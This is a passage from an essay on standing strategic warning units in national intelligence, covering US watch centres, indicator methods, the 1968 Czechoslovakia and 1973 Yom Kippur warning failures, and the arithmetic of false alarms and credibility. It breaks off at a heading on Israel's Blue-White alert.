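# Standing strategic warning units in national intelligence

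## What strategic warning is and which bodies have been set up to provide it

Strategic warning is notice to senior decision-makers of a possible grave event, such as a surprise attack, early enough for them to prepare for it or prevent it. Many intelligence officers occasionally give such notice as part of other work. Several states have also kept small standing bodies whose main duty is to anticipate surprise. They range from groups that check incoming reports against a list of danger signs to teams that argue against the accepted view.

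Grave surprises are rare, so even a warning unit that works well may raise alarms for years without the events it warns of happening, and leaders may stop listening. The main question about such units is whether they can keep their influence in these conditions. This now matters outside defence too, because governments have begun to set up bodies that watch for dangers from advanced AI, and these may also have to warn of events without precedent.

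### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that an attack is likely, given well before it begins. For example, an analyst might see an air force moving to forward bases and conclude, weeks before any bombers take off, that an attack is likely. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack has begun or is about to begin, as when radar picks up bombers in flight. American officials treated the two as separate jobs during the Cold War. *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (1961) estimated how much notice intelligence could give of a Soviet attack, and it excluded radar and missile detection.

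The definition of strategic warning has changed a good deal since 1975, when US officials tied it to named adversaries. According to CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), strategic warning meant the earliest possible warning that the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China or North Korea was considering military action beyond its borders, or was using its forces abroad in ways that might lead to a confrontation with the United States.

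Four years later Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, defined warning more broadly in a directive, *National Intelligence Warning* (1979). It covered the measures and information that keep the President, the National Security Council and the armed forces from being surprised by "foreign events of major importance" to US security. The directive defined strategic warning as information, at any time before hostilities began, about a threat of hostilities against the United States or hostilities that might involve its forces. Tactical warning was notification that the enemy had begun hostilities, at any time between the launch of an attack and its arrival. Turner's general definition of warning included strategic warning but not tactical warning.

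The definitions no longer listed enemies, but they were not quite consistent with each other. A revolution in a friendly country could be an event of major importance without threatening hostilities against Americans. Officials had practical reasons for the wider aim. A subcommittee explained in CIA's *Strategic Warning Staff* (1981) that most failures of warning had involved neither force against US troops nor force by the Soviet Union, China or North Korea. By then, the intelligence agencies had issued 31 Alert Memoranda, their formal notices of a potential crisis, since a senior post for warning was created in 1978. Twenty-four of them concerned places other than the Soviet Union and China.

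Later writers have mostly distinguished strategic from tactical warning by time. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, reviewed some sixty years of definitions and found that some writers placed strategic warning "six months to two years" before the event and others "months to years", with tactical warning at days to weeks. Others go by the breadth of the danger, the rank of the person warned, or the resources available for a response. Proctor, a specialist on the intelligence staff of the US Joint Chiefs, objects to any fixed span because an army may take months to prepare an invasion, while the response to a new technology can require research and budgets that governments must settle years ahead. If strategic warning begins at six months, the office responsible for it can also decline to look at anything nearer, so both it and the office responsible for tactical warning may miss a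 danger that is drawing closer.

Proctor instead proposes two definitions. As a mission, warning is the process by which intelligence services identify, characterise and monitor threats and communicate them persuasively, in time for a response. As a communication, it is an explicit message to a decision-maker about a possible change for the worse, intended to persuade and to prompt an informed decision. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) added a third sense, warning as a mindset, and recommended phasing out the words "strategic" and "tactical".

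The objection to fixed time spans is sound, but a definition can avoid them by calling a warning strategic if it gives leaders enough time to prepare for a threat or prevent it. The old pair of terms also remains useful, because the founders of warning units used it to decide what those units should do. The two kinds of warning can work together. In a case that Proctor (2025) discusses in a review of *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, general warnings about foreign purchases of companies helped Norway establish a legal framework, which the authorities later used to act on specific warnings about the sale of one firm to a buyer with Russian connections.

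### Grabo's rule and the two kinds of failure

The idea of warning as a communication owes much to Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who spent most of her career on warning. She wrote a classified textbook on the subject in the early 1970s, and a shortened version came out in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*. In it she wrote that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned.

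The second half of the rule is harder to meet. An official who receives a long paper with an ominous possibility mentioned deep inside it, but has time to read only the first paragraph, has not been warned. A statement that an adversary can attack if it chooses to may even sound reassuring, because it suggests that the adversary has not yet decided, when most of the evidence is that it has. Grabo noted that after the event, agencies would go back through their publications and pick out such phrases to show how well they had reported.

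Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, who edited the collection that Proctor reviewed, divide warning failures into two types. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service does not detect the threat or does not report it. In a Type B failure, the service reports the threat but policymakers do not act.

China's entry into the Korean War shows how hard it can be to classify a warning failure. By Grabo's account, US intelligence first detected Chinese forces in Korea around 26 October 1950, and their massive offensive began on 26 November. On 15 November the interagency committee that judged enemy intentions reached a conclusion she considered a substantial warning, though it could have been clearer and more forceful. Nobody ordered a halt to the American and allied advance towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, or prepared defences against a major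 attack. This looks like a Type B failure, but Grabo adds that no one can really establish who read the judgment, how many believed it or what weight it carried. If General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the field, never took it in, then by her own rule he had no warning, and the failure was at least partly Type A.

The question of sorting rests on a dispute about how far a warning unit must go to persuade leaders. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, reputedly complained: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." For Grabo, the warning function has failed if leaders do not take the action that the danger requires, however good the analysis was. The handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's formal warning system, has a less demanding standard. It defines a successful warning, Proctor notes, as one that enables a decision, which may be a decision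 to do nothing. Both standards have drawbacks. Western intelligence services are supposed to stay out of policy, and a unit held responsible for whether leaders act will be tempted to advocate policies. Under the handbook's standard, a unit could count itself successful even if leaders heard it out and ignored it every time.

### Current intelligence and long-range estimates

Current intelligence is the daily reporting and analysis of current events. It draws on the same reports as warning, and writers have worried for decades that it will absorb warning. In *A Watchman for All Seasons*, an article for a CIA journal, Euan Davis explained the difference between the two with an imaginary crisis. A large power, Great Frusina, threatens its small neighbour Outer Riding, which has a defence pact with the United States. The political analyst suspects that Great Frusina's leaders want to distract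 discontented groups at home. The economic analyst works out how long the army would need to organise its supplies, and the military analyst counts the units on exercise near the border.

The warning analyst wonders whether the quarrel might be cover for a surprise attack on the United States, and so looks for different evidence, such as submarines outside their usual waters, the state of the heavy bombers, and art treasures leaving the capital in crates. Moving the art would be significant because Outer Riding has no bombers or missiles that could reach the city. Davis saw no mystique in this work. He considered the warning analyst a current intelligence analyst with different instructions, and the only one whose sole duty was warning.

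Grabo thought the gap was wider. She argued that the best warning analysis comes from rereading weeks or months of material, including items that looked ridiculous when they arrived. A daily publication has no room for most of this material. It may also mislead readers, because the last ten days or two weeks before a planned attack can bring fewer new signs than the period before, and a report with little new in it suggests that the threat has eased. Secrecy also keeps some information out. In October 1962, the usual intelligence publications could not mention the Soviet missiles in Cuba for the whole week between their discovery and President Kennedy's announcement. In a crisis, the line analysts, who routinely cover a country or subject, also have to handle a flood of reports and requests for briefings. Grabo thought the best justification for separate warning staffs was that their members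 could spend all their time on in-depth research.

The writer of a long-range estimate usually asks what is most likely to happen in a country or field over the coming years, whereas a warning analyst starts with an outcome that would do great harm and asks whether the evidence could fit it. The literature Proctor surveyed often describes the warning approach as a preference for possibilities over probabilities. In 1992, a task force on warning told the Director of Central Intelligence that warning analysts identify threatening developments because they set out to do so, and that other analysts mostly do not.

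Grabo, however, called warning an assessment of probabilities, and Davis cautioned that an analyst who only cried wolf would be useless. Warning of possibilities is compatible with assessing probabilities if the two apply at different stages. A possible threat is reason enough to investigate, but a President deciding whether to move troops needs some idea of how likely it is.

### Pearl Harbor and the case for separate bodies

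The case for giving this work to a separate body starts with 7 December 1941, when Japanese aircraft surprised the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), by Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the American research institute RAND Corporation, gives the best-known explanation of why a government that could read top-secret Japanese codes was so unprepared. Her explanation was based on the difference between signals, the reports that pointed to the coming attack, and noise, the much larger mass of incomplete and conflicting reports around them.

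Some intelligence marked Pearl Harbor as a possible target. Other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to the summary in History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Earlier indications of an impending attack had also acted like false alarms and lowered the country's guard.

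If scattered signals were the problem, one remedy was to have a single body collect and compare them. But in Wohlstetter's account, the noise remains even after one body has collected the reports, and each alarm that comes to nothing may make the next one easier to dismiss.

American officials had acted on the first point long before her book appeared. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, President Truman reportedly asked who was keeping track of all the indications, though the story may be apocryphal, according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter in a history of early Cold War warning. In 1949 State Department officials suggested a Watch Committee to pool what the departments knew of Soviet intentions, but the CIA resisted because it regarded the task as its own. The Army revived the proposal in January 1950. The State Department wanted a body in which items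 would be "juxtaposed, compared with each other, discussed, and jointly evaluated". Officials were still negotiating the committee's charter when North Korea invaded the South that June.

### The kinds of warning unit

The Watch Committee that emerged in the autumn of 1950 was the first major American example of a watch centre, a unit that tracks a fixed list of indicators and reports changes. An indicator is an observable step that an adversary would probably take before the feared event, such as calling up reservists. The committee's members, senior officers from the main agencies, normally met once a week. *Monitoring of War Indicators* puts their permanent staff, the National Indications Center, at 25 people.

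A second model gives responsibility for warning to one senior official, who relies largely on analysts who work for others. The US example was the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. Challenge units test or argue against the prevailing assessment. Some use a devil's advocate, a person or office assigned to argue the other side whether or not they believe it. Others are red cells, small teams that write unconventional scenarios and alternative interpretations to provoke thought. Foresight units study possible developments years or decades ahead, a much longer period than most warning covers.

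A state can also make all its line analysts responsible for warning instead of setting up a separate unit, an arrangement known as distributed warning. The head of US intelligence took this approach when he introduced the Alert Memorandum. In CIA's *Intelligence Warning*, he described warning as the responsibility of the whole intelligence community and ruled out a special office to produce the memorandum. A CIA editor's note to a paper by Jack Davis (2003) expressed the same view, that "every analyst is a warning analyst". The two approaches can overlap. Turner's 1979 directive made every intelligence organisation responsible for detecting danger and also established a special officer for warning.

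Some offices recur in this history. The Director of Central Intelligence headed both the CIA and the US intelligence community until 2005, when a new Director of National Intelligence took over the community role. National Intelligence Officers each lead analysis of one region or subject across all the agencies, and since 1979 they have formed the National Intelligence Council. In Israel, the military intelligence directorate, a branch of the armed forces, has the main responsibility for judging whether war is likely. Its control department is a challenge unit whose job is to dispute the directorate's own assessments.

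American records conflict on two of the founding dates. The CIA subcommittee of 1981 dated the Strategic Warning Staff, the successor to the National Indications Center, to 1974, but the founding directive, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Strategic Warning* (1975), took effect on 3 March 1975, and a CIA memorandum from the same week confirms the later date. The post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning existed from October 1978, but Turner's directive did not formally establish it until May 1979. The table gives the usual years for its last three bodies, but the evidence for these is weaker than for the American dates before them. A dash means that a body still exists or the year is uncertain.

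| Body | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee | 1950 | 1975 |
| National Indications Center | 1954 | 1975 |
| Strategic Warning Staff | 1975 | – |
| National Intelligence Officer for Warning | 1978 | 2011 |
| Israel's control department | 1974 | – |
| CIA Red Cell | 2001 | – |
| Strategic Futures Group | – | 2025 |

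## How a watch centre turns indicators into a warning

The Watch Committee and its staff at the National Indications Center relied on one method. Analysts worked out how an enemy would have to prepare for an attack, asked collectors to look for signs of those preparations, and judged whether the signs amounted to a threat. Grabo, a senior researcher and writer for the committee throughout its existence, and Thomas Patton, who also did this work, both described it in detail. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* explained the system to readers of a CIA journal while it was still taking shape.

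### Imagining the attack and listing the steps

Patton wanted analysts to assume that the Soviet Union and its allies were looking for a good moment to start a war. They should also assume that the enemy would try to achieve surprise, perhaps by attacking in a calm period, and might attack before it had the forces Americans would think necessary. Any of these assumptions could be wrong in a particular case, but an analyst who kept them in mind would treat every military exercise as a possible deployment or rehearsal.

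In about 1948, American agencies began listing the steps an enemy would have to take before attacking. Warning analysts call each step on such a list an indicator, and a piece of evidence that someone is taking it an indication. If the indicator is a call-up of reservists, a report that men in one town have received their call-up papers is an indication.

According to Grabo, the compilers of indicator lists drew on general military logic, what they knew of the country's doctrine, and its behaviour in recent crises. They learned most from crises that ended in fighting, because when a crisis faded away, nobody could be sure which preparations had been real.

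Patton's planned set of lists was enormous. It included a general list and detailed ones for subjects such as civil defence, military medicine and the weather service. Others were for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow might notice closed underground stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, and a traveller could watch for certain things from a train window. Other lists covered places and units where any activity would matter, such as an air transport unit suspected of existing only to deliver nuclear weapons. Patton admitted that the compilers had not yet produced anything satisfactory for Soviet missiles.

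He also sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range preparations to steps taken just before an attack. The agencies later mostly dropped this scheme because, as Grabo explained, an army may take a supposedly last-minute step months early or complete all its preparations in a few days, as Soviet forces did before they crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956.

### Collecting and recording

Grabo thought that the indicator list, which every collector in the field was supposed to carry and check events against, was in practice one more document to keep in the safe. When something ominous began to happen, collectors needed to know exactly what to look for in their own area and to be relieved of routine requests. Patton described how analysts who saw one major indicator could use the list to see which others ought to accompany it, then ask the field about those. He also proposed saving some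 of the riskier collection missions for periods of alert.

The staff tried various ways to track the results, including card files, coloured display boards and long rolls of shelf paper with events entered by date and area. Some suggested a machine that would store weighted reports and give a "temperature" reading of the danger. Patton was wary of this because both the reports and the weights would often be guesses.

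Grabo's preferred tool was a plain chronology. The analyst enters every odd event, rumour or reported plan under the day it happened, which may be weeks before the report arrived, along with any actions by the analyst's own side that could have provoked it. Preparations that began around the same time then appear together, even if the reports came in months apart. Grabo suspected that so few people kept chronologies mainly because the work is slow.

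Interpreting indicators depends on knowing what is normal, and Grabo was blunt about how little analysts knew. She estimated that things are fairly normal about 95 per cent of the time. A weekly statement that nothing unusual was happening would therefore usually be correct even if no information had come in, but its readers would probably think it rested on a good deal of evidence. Quiet can also be a bad sign, because armies preparing to fight usually stop routine training and call their troops back from the field.

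### Weighing the pattern and writing the judgement

Warning analysts have to generalise from a sample. If they see three units mobilising, they assume that others are mobilising out of sight. This has brought them into conflict with order-of-battle analysts, who keep the register of an enemy's units and normally want each unit identified and located before they record a change.

In the summer of 1950, many reports described Chinese troops moving north, and warning analysts wanted to report a major build-up in Manchuria, next to Korea. The order-of-battle analysts would not move units on the map until they had identified them. Until the end of August, they did not let the watch reports mention that any part of the army group concerned had reached Manchuria, and they did not raise their estimate of Chinese strength there until about 1 October. Grabo believed that the order-of-battle analysts'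 rules delayed warning by at least six weeks.

Calling up half a million reservists deserves more weight as an indication than a hostile speech, because it is expensive and disruptive and a government is less likely to do it for show. Grabo also gave great weight to supplies and medical preparations, and to steps that armies hardly ever take in peacetime, such as assigning interpreters to front-line units. She advised analysts to ask of each item whether it was a likely preparation for war, for peace or for something in between, so that they would not drop an unpopular explanation without examining it.

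Frank Denny, who directed the National Indications Center in the early 1960s, saw a basic difficulty with the method. In an unpublished paper that Grabo quotes, he described an attack as a sequence in which leaders decide, staffs plan, and forces carry out the plan. Analysts see fragments of the last stage and infer the decision from them. But they will count a troop movement as a preparation only if they already accept that the enemy might attack. Analysts who find an attack inconceivable will explain each movement in some other way, and the evidence will never accumulate. Denny concluded that the political assessment shapes the whole process from the start.

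Analysts must finally put their judgment in writing, and Patton envisaged them doing so in a series of warnings. They might at first express only unease, and later say that war could be close if certain further steps followed. In the last warning, they would state without conditions that an attack was coming. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), also expected several increasingly firm warnings, and thought it simplistic to imagine that analysts reach a point where they can issue one clear and final alarm.

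### The Watch Committee's week

The Deputy Director of Central Intelligence chaired the committee, whose members were mostly generals or senior colonels. An intelligence officer was on duty at the National Indications Center around the clock. Patton described the work as following a weekly cycle in quiet times.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| Friday to Monday noon | The centre and the agencies screen incoming reports |
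| Monday afternoon | The centre sends the agencies a draft agenda |
| Tuesday | Each agency holds its own "pre-watch" meeting |
| Wednesday | The committee reviews the evidence for two to three hours and drafts its conclusions at the table; members then clear them with the agency heads |
| Thursday | Analysts across the agencies comment on the draft report, and the centre revises it |
| Friday | The printed report goes out |

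The agency heads sat together as the United States Intelligence Board, and the conclusions appeared as the Board's views, so every agency had to accept the wording. Patton conceded that the procedure was "sometimes ponderous", but he thought it good training because people who argued over small points every week could agree quickly when it mattered. On occasion, a conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after the call to meet. He also believed that joint review kept the specialists from raising too many false alarms. One former chairman cared less about what went into the report than about making the committee examine each possible indication carefully.

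The committee watched for a narrow range of threats. Euan Davis wrote in *A Watchman for All Seasons* that its main task was to look for preparations for an early attack on the United States, its forces overseas or its allies. Historically, it had largely confined itself to the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In 1968 Alexander Dubček's Communist government in Czechoslovakia began reforms that Soviet leaders feared would end their control of the country. Grabo followed the crisis as a warning analyst and discusses it repeatedly in her textbook. The sequence below comes from her account.

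| Date | Soviet actions | US intelligence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 May | Some units mobilise and move to the Czechoslovak border | Misses the call-up of reservists |
| June | Troops enter Czechoslovakia for an announced exercise | Cannot establish how many |
| Second half of July | Large mobilisation; the army takes civilian trucks and drivers at the height of the harvest; Moscow announces a "rear services exercise" | Recognises the mobilisation largely from Soviet announcements |
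| Late July and early August | Forces enter Poland, making 11 or 12 Soviet divisions there instead of the usual two | Learns of it first from tourists and other travellers; is slow to accept the extra divisions |
| About 1 August | Most of the invasion force is in place | Judges the force highly ready to invade |
| 10 August | Moscow announces the end of the supply "exercise" | Has already relaxed, because no attack came in the first days of August |
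| 20–21 August | Invasion | |

This was a strong case by the method's standards. The build-up of Soviet combat power was the largest since the Second World War, bigger than the force used in Hungary. The announced exercises were a pretext, and the crisis had wrecked the army's summer training programme. Grabo thought the supplies were the most telling evidence because she could see no use for so much transport and fuel except in an invasion, whereas Moscow might have moved divisions to the border just to frighten Dubček.

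Even so, analysts disagreed about what the troop movements meant, which was the difficulty Denny had described. In mid-July one group believed that the Soviet Union had matured since 1956 and would not risk its relations with Washington and with Communist parties in the West. This group tended to see the movements as more pressure on Prague. The other group thought Soviet leaders would do whatever was needed to keep Czechoslovakia, and it saw the movements as preparations for an invasion.

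US intelligence was about half right. It saw that the force could invade, but treated the build-up as equally consistent with a bluff. Relaxing in early August was clearly a mistake, because the supply effort was still going on and the danger was growing. Some important reports about Soviet intentions apparently never reached senior officials, partly because there was so much else to send them. Grabo had a stake in this account, since she had argued for years that people ignored indications. But the invasion showed that the analysts who had taken the build-up at face value were right on the main point.

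### The Watch Report of 4 October 1973

Five years later the method failed outright. Two days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the United States Intelligence Board's *Combined Watch Report* (1973) included just two sentences on the Middle East in its released text. It said that an outbreak of major hostilities "remains unlikely for the immediate future". It also said that the risk of local fighting had "increased slightly" because Syria was building up its forces near the Golan Heights, and that Egyptian exercises, under way since late September, might add to the chance of incidents.

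There were many indications. Egypt was massing forces along the Suez Canal, and Syria was sending units to the front line, secretly where it could. CIA briefings from that week, quoted in Tablet magazine, noted that the Egyptian exercises seemed larger and more realistic than earlier ones. A post-mortem in December 1973 called the evidence "plentiful and ominous", according to an essay published with records of the war (CIA, 2012).

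But analysts had a harmless explanation for each sign. Egypt had perhaps put its air force and air defences on alert in case Israel overreacted to the exercise. In a CIA report of 3 October, a Syrian officer said his country's units were massing because they feared an Israeli attack. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* relates that the CIA's Middle East expert, Samuel Hoskinson, believed Egypt was exercising as it had in the previous two years. Israeli intelligence reasoned similarly. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* points out that Egypt had held such exercises almost every year, and each time Israelis had worried and nothing had happened.

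Analysts readily accepted these explanations because they had largely ruled out an attack. They thought the Arab armies were too weak, and, according to CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, they did not consider that leaders might start a war they could well lose for political gain. On the morning of the attack, the CIA argued in its daily bulletin that a military move made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria's president.

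An intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, correctly concluded that war was coming, and her colleagues gradually came to agree. The agency had no authority to publish finished assessments, so it could not circulate the warning itself. She met with scepticism when she briefed the CIA on 4 October, and the Watch Report came out that afternoon.

The Watch Committee held a special session at nine in the morning on 6 October, after fighting had begun. It still found "no hard evidence" of a major coordinated offensive and suggested that each side had been reacting to the other's moves (Watch Committee, 1973). The post-mortem, quoted in Chris Batchelder's *Combating Surprise*, called the earlier analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Charles Allen, who had helped write the 4 October report, told a conference decades later, "In retrospect,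 I don't know why we didn't give more warning" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

Grabo held that poor analysis had often done more damage than poor collection, and October 1973 fits her view well. Under her guidelines, a troop build-up beyond any reasonable defensive need is probably preparation for an attack. An analyst who followed them would at least have had to explain why the Syrian build-up was an exception. William Colby, the new Director of Central Intelligence, also blamed interpretation more than missing facts, and asked for some automatic challenge to the agreed view. His idea became a proposal for a devil's advocate.

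### Weak points, and Grabo's replies

Indicators are better evidence of what an enemy can do than of what it has decided to do. Patton accepted this for local crises, where an army may be fully ready while its government is still undecided. Grabo argued that a great build-up is often the best evidence of intent, because states do not usually pay for one unless they expect to use it. In the spring of 1944, for example, German generals had no reason to think that the Allied armies in Britain might be a bluff. She also held that a judgement of intent can be right even if no attack follows. In 1962 the United States refrained from bombing the Soviet missile bases in Cuba only because Moscow agreed to remove the missiles.

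I would not press this as far as she did.

Her main examples (Korea, Hungary, Czechoslovakia) all ended in attacks, and a fair test would also have to count the build-ups that no attack followed. If a warning still counts as correct when the attack is cancelled, it is also hard to show that any warning was wrong.

Military exercises look like preparations for war, and an attacker can announce one as cover. Grabo argued that real preparations go further. Armies on exercise seldom lay mines, empty their reserve depots or call up large numbers of doctors, and they often train well away from the place where they would attack. These differences help only if collectors can see them. Location was little help in 1973, because Egypt held its exercise next to the Suez Canal, which it was about to cross.

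A slow build-up is hard to recognise as a warning because people get used to it after some months. Grabo's chronology is a sensible defence, since it puts the first movements next to the latest ones. It works less well against routine activity. For example, a careful chronology of Egyptian exercises before 1973 would have shown a series of harmless precedents.

Lists also cover only what their compilers have imagined. Grabo agreed that every crisis produced something no list had included, which was another reason to record all anomalies, listed or not. But in her view, even that would not have been enough to predict that East Germany would close the border inside Berlin in August 1961. Analysts had studied the evidence carefully, and it suggested that East Germany would instead close the routes into the city from the surrounding countryside. She struggled to find any indication that they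 had overlooked.

She criticised agreed wording most sharply, writing that bringing more people into a judgement often diluted it for the sake of unanimity. In crisis after crisis, the people who were right had been a minority within every agency. The usual remedy, a footnote recording one agency's dissent, did not help because no agency as a whole dissented. She wanted experienced minorities to get a proper hearing, and supervisors to stop order-of-battle analysts from vetoing what warning analysts could report. Supervisors would still have to recognise which minority was worth hearing, and in October 1973 they could easily have overlooked an intern at another agency.

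### The Strategic Warning Staff

A review was already under way when the October war began. CIA's March 1975 memorandum on the change traces the latest round of criticism to a study commissioned in late 1972 and does not mention the war. It notes that the Watch Committee, along with its centre, had attracted criticism over many years but "had never really changed its way of doing business". A 1974 CIA report summarised the views of officers who had taken part in the committee's work. They still saw a need for a body that would prod the agencies to look for signs of attack, but they wanted it to run more efficiently, sit close to the analysts and communications it depended on, and concentrate on the more direct threats to the United States, especially from the Soviet Union and China.

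An interagency group settled the details, and the new Strategic Warning Staff started work in March 1975. It had places for ten analysts, while the old centre had once employed 25 people, and it shared premises with the Pentagon's military intelligence centre. A CIA officer ran it under a general from the Defense Intelligence Agency, who became the Director of Central Intelligence's special assistant for strategic warning. A monthly report replaced the weekly one. In an emergency, the special assistant could send a warning notice directly to the President and the National Security Council.

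The biggest change was that the staff controlled the wording. It would ask the agencies for contributions and record any major disagreement, but it could publish its own interpretation. The planners hoped this would avoid the much-criticised "least common denominator approach". Grabo had asked for a similar arrangement. The staff's definition of strategic warning still named only Communist adversaries, however, so it would have excluded another build-up by Egypt and Syria.

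## When to sound the alarm, and what unconfirmed alarms do to credibility

The special assistant for strategic warning had to decide how much evidence justified sending the President an emergency notice. If he waited until he was nearly certain, the notice would probably come too late to be useful, but the President might stop reading the notices if he sent one whenever something looked odd.

### The decision rule

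A simple rule covers this choice. It is worth acting on a warning when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss that acting would avert, is greater than the cost of acting:

probability × loss averted > cost of acting

If acting costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, the threshold probability for acting is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Above that, a government does better on average by acting, even if the threat usually doesn't materialize. Weather researchers use the same rule. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the example of a manager who can pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if they freeze. The manager should salt them whenever the chance of a freeze is at least 20%.

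The loss in the rule includes only what acting can still avert, which shrinks as an attack gets closer. With a month's notice, mobilising might avert a loss of 20, so a 5% chance of attack would justify it. With a day's notice, it might avert a loss of only 2, so it would be justified only if the government thought an attack more likely than not. The threshold therefore rises as the evidence improves, which is why strategic warning so often means asking leaders to act on low probabilities. John Bird, a former National Intelligence Officer for Warning whom Proctor quotes, said that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." A warning can also come too early, before leaders have any measure they could use, so Proctor argues that warning officers need to know when leaders must decide, as well as how fast the threat is developing.

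Each possible measure has its own probability threshold. If a partial alert costs 0.1 and would avert a loss of 10, it is worth ordering once the probability exceeds 1%, long before a general mobilisation makes sense. This is a good reason for analysts to write the series of increasingly firm warnings that Patton and Grabo expected, because leaders can respond to an early, uncertain warning with a low-cost precaution.

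The rule also divides the work between the warning unit, which can estimate the probability, and leaders, who alone can decide how much a mobilisation would cost them and how much they fear the loss. If the unit keeps quiet until it thinks leaders ought to act, it replaces their priorities with its own guess. LeClerc similarly objects to forecasters adjusting their advice to reduce false alarms, since this imposes "an externally generated risk tolerance on decision makers".

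So far the rule ignores the damage an unconfirmed alarm may do to the credibility of the next one. Mark Roulston and Leonard Smith (2004) analysed the fable of the boy who cried wolf in these terms and showed that the best threshold depends on how badly people tolerate false alarms, as well as on cost and loss. Suppose an unconfirmed alarm does future damage worth 0.5, on the same scale as the other figures. If *p* is the probability of the event, acting now is worthwhile only when 20*p* is greater than 1 + 0.5(1 − *p*), so the threshold rises from 5% to about 7%. Only evidence can settle how large that damage really is.

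### Why good warning looks mostly wrong

Take a hypothetical warning unit that watches for an event with a 2% chance of happening each year. The unit gives its judgement once a year. It detects 80% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet years. Over a thousand years, its record would on average look like this:

| | Event happens | Quiet year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
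| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are right, or about one in seven. The unit is quite good at its job, but quiet years are so much more common than real events that even a modest error rate produces many more false alarms than true ones.

Every one of these alarms is still worth acting on, because 14% is well above the 5% threshold. With the same costs as before, a government that never acted would lose 400 over the thousand years (20 events at 20 each). One that acted every year would spend 1,000. One that acted on every alarm, and only then, would spend 114 on precautions and lose 80 to the four events the unit missed. Its total of 194 is about half the loss from never acting, even though the unit is wrong six times out of seven.

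The unit sounds an alarm about once every nine years, and a correct one about once every 62 years. An officer with a thirty-year career would see about three false alarms on average, and would have a 62% chance of never seeing a correct one. A president who serves eight years would have an 88% chance of never seeing a correct one.

The unit could make its alarms more reliable by demanding more evidence before sounding them, but it would then miss more real events. Suppose a stricter standard cut false alarms to 2% of quiet years and detection to 40% of real cases. About 29% of the unit's alarms would then be right, twice the earlier share. A leader who judged the unit only by that share would reward it for the change, even though the total cost to the government would rise from 194 to about 268.

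### What quiet years should teach

A long quiet period is some evidence that the danger was smaller than people thought, but it is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose an observer thinks an event is equally likely to have a 2% or a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and twenty years pass without it. If the true annual risk is 2%, the chance of twenty quiet years is 67% (0.98^20). If it is 0.1%, the chance is 98%.

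Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the new probability of the higher risk is 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.98), or about 41%. The observer should move from 50% to 41%, and the evidence doesn't justify a larger drop. The probability is still 32% after forty quiet years and falls to 13% only after a century.

Overreacting to the quiet years can easily change the decision. Over the twenty years, the observer's average estimate of the yearly risk falls from 1.05% to 0.87%. If the hypothetical unit then sounds an alarm, the observer should put the chance of the event at 6% to 7%, which is still enough to justify acting. Someone who had treated the quiet years as proof that the risk was 0.1% would put the chance at less than 1% and do nothing.

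Quiet years are even poorer evidence about the unit itself. A worthless unit that sounds the alarm at random in one year out of ten would raise false alarms just as often, so an observer could not distinguish the two however many quiet years passed. A single real event is much better evidence, because the good unit has an 80% chance of warning of it and the random one has a 10% chance. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely should become 89% confident that the unit is the good one if it gave warning, and only 18% confident if it did not.

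Leaders can check how often the unit raises the alarm in quiet years. If this hypothetical unit raised it in more than about 31% of those years, the chance that any given alarm was correct would fall below the 5% threshold, and leaders would be right to stop acting on its alarms. Below that rate, false alarms are understandably irritating, but they are not a reason to ignore the next alarm.

All these calculations assume that the risk is the same every year, which is a better assumption for floods than for the actions of governments. Twenty quiet years under one foreign leader may be of little use for predicting how his successor will behave, and a crisis can multiply the risk within weeks.

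### Wrong, early or averted

The sums also depend on knowing afterwards which alarms were right. An unconfirmed alarm may have been mistaken or early, or the response to it may have averted the event, and an outside observer can't tell which. Anyone who scored the American concern about Czechoslovakia on 10 August 1968 would have marked it wrong, but Soviet-led forces invaded eleven days later.

Averted events distort the record more seriously. Suppose the hypothetical government responds to every alarm and deters eight of the 16 attacks that the unit correctly warned of. Those eight alarms now look false, and the unit's apparent success rate falls from 14% to 7%, although the unit is just as good as before and the country is safer. If the government deterred all 16, the unit would appear to an outsider to have been wrong every time, with 114 unconfirmed alarms and four attacks that came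 without warning.

A bad unit can excuse a false alarm by claiming that its warning prevented the attack. To tell a prevented attack from a false alarm, investigators need evidence from the adversary, such as a cancelled order to attack. That evidence may take decades to come out, and memoirs are not always reliable.

### Israel's Blue-White alert

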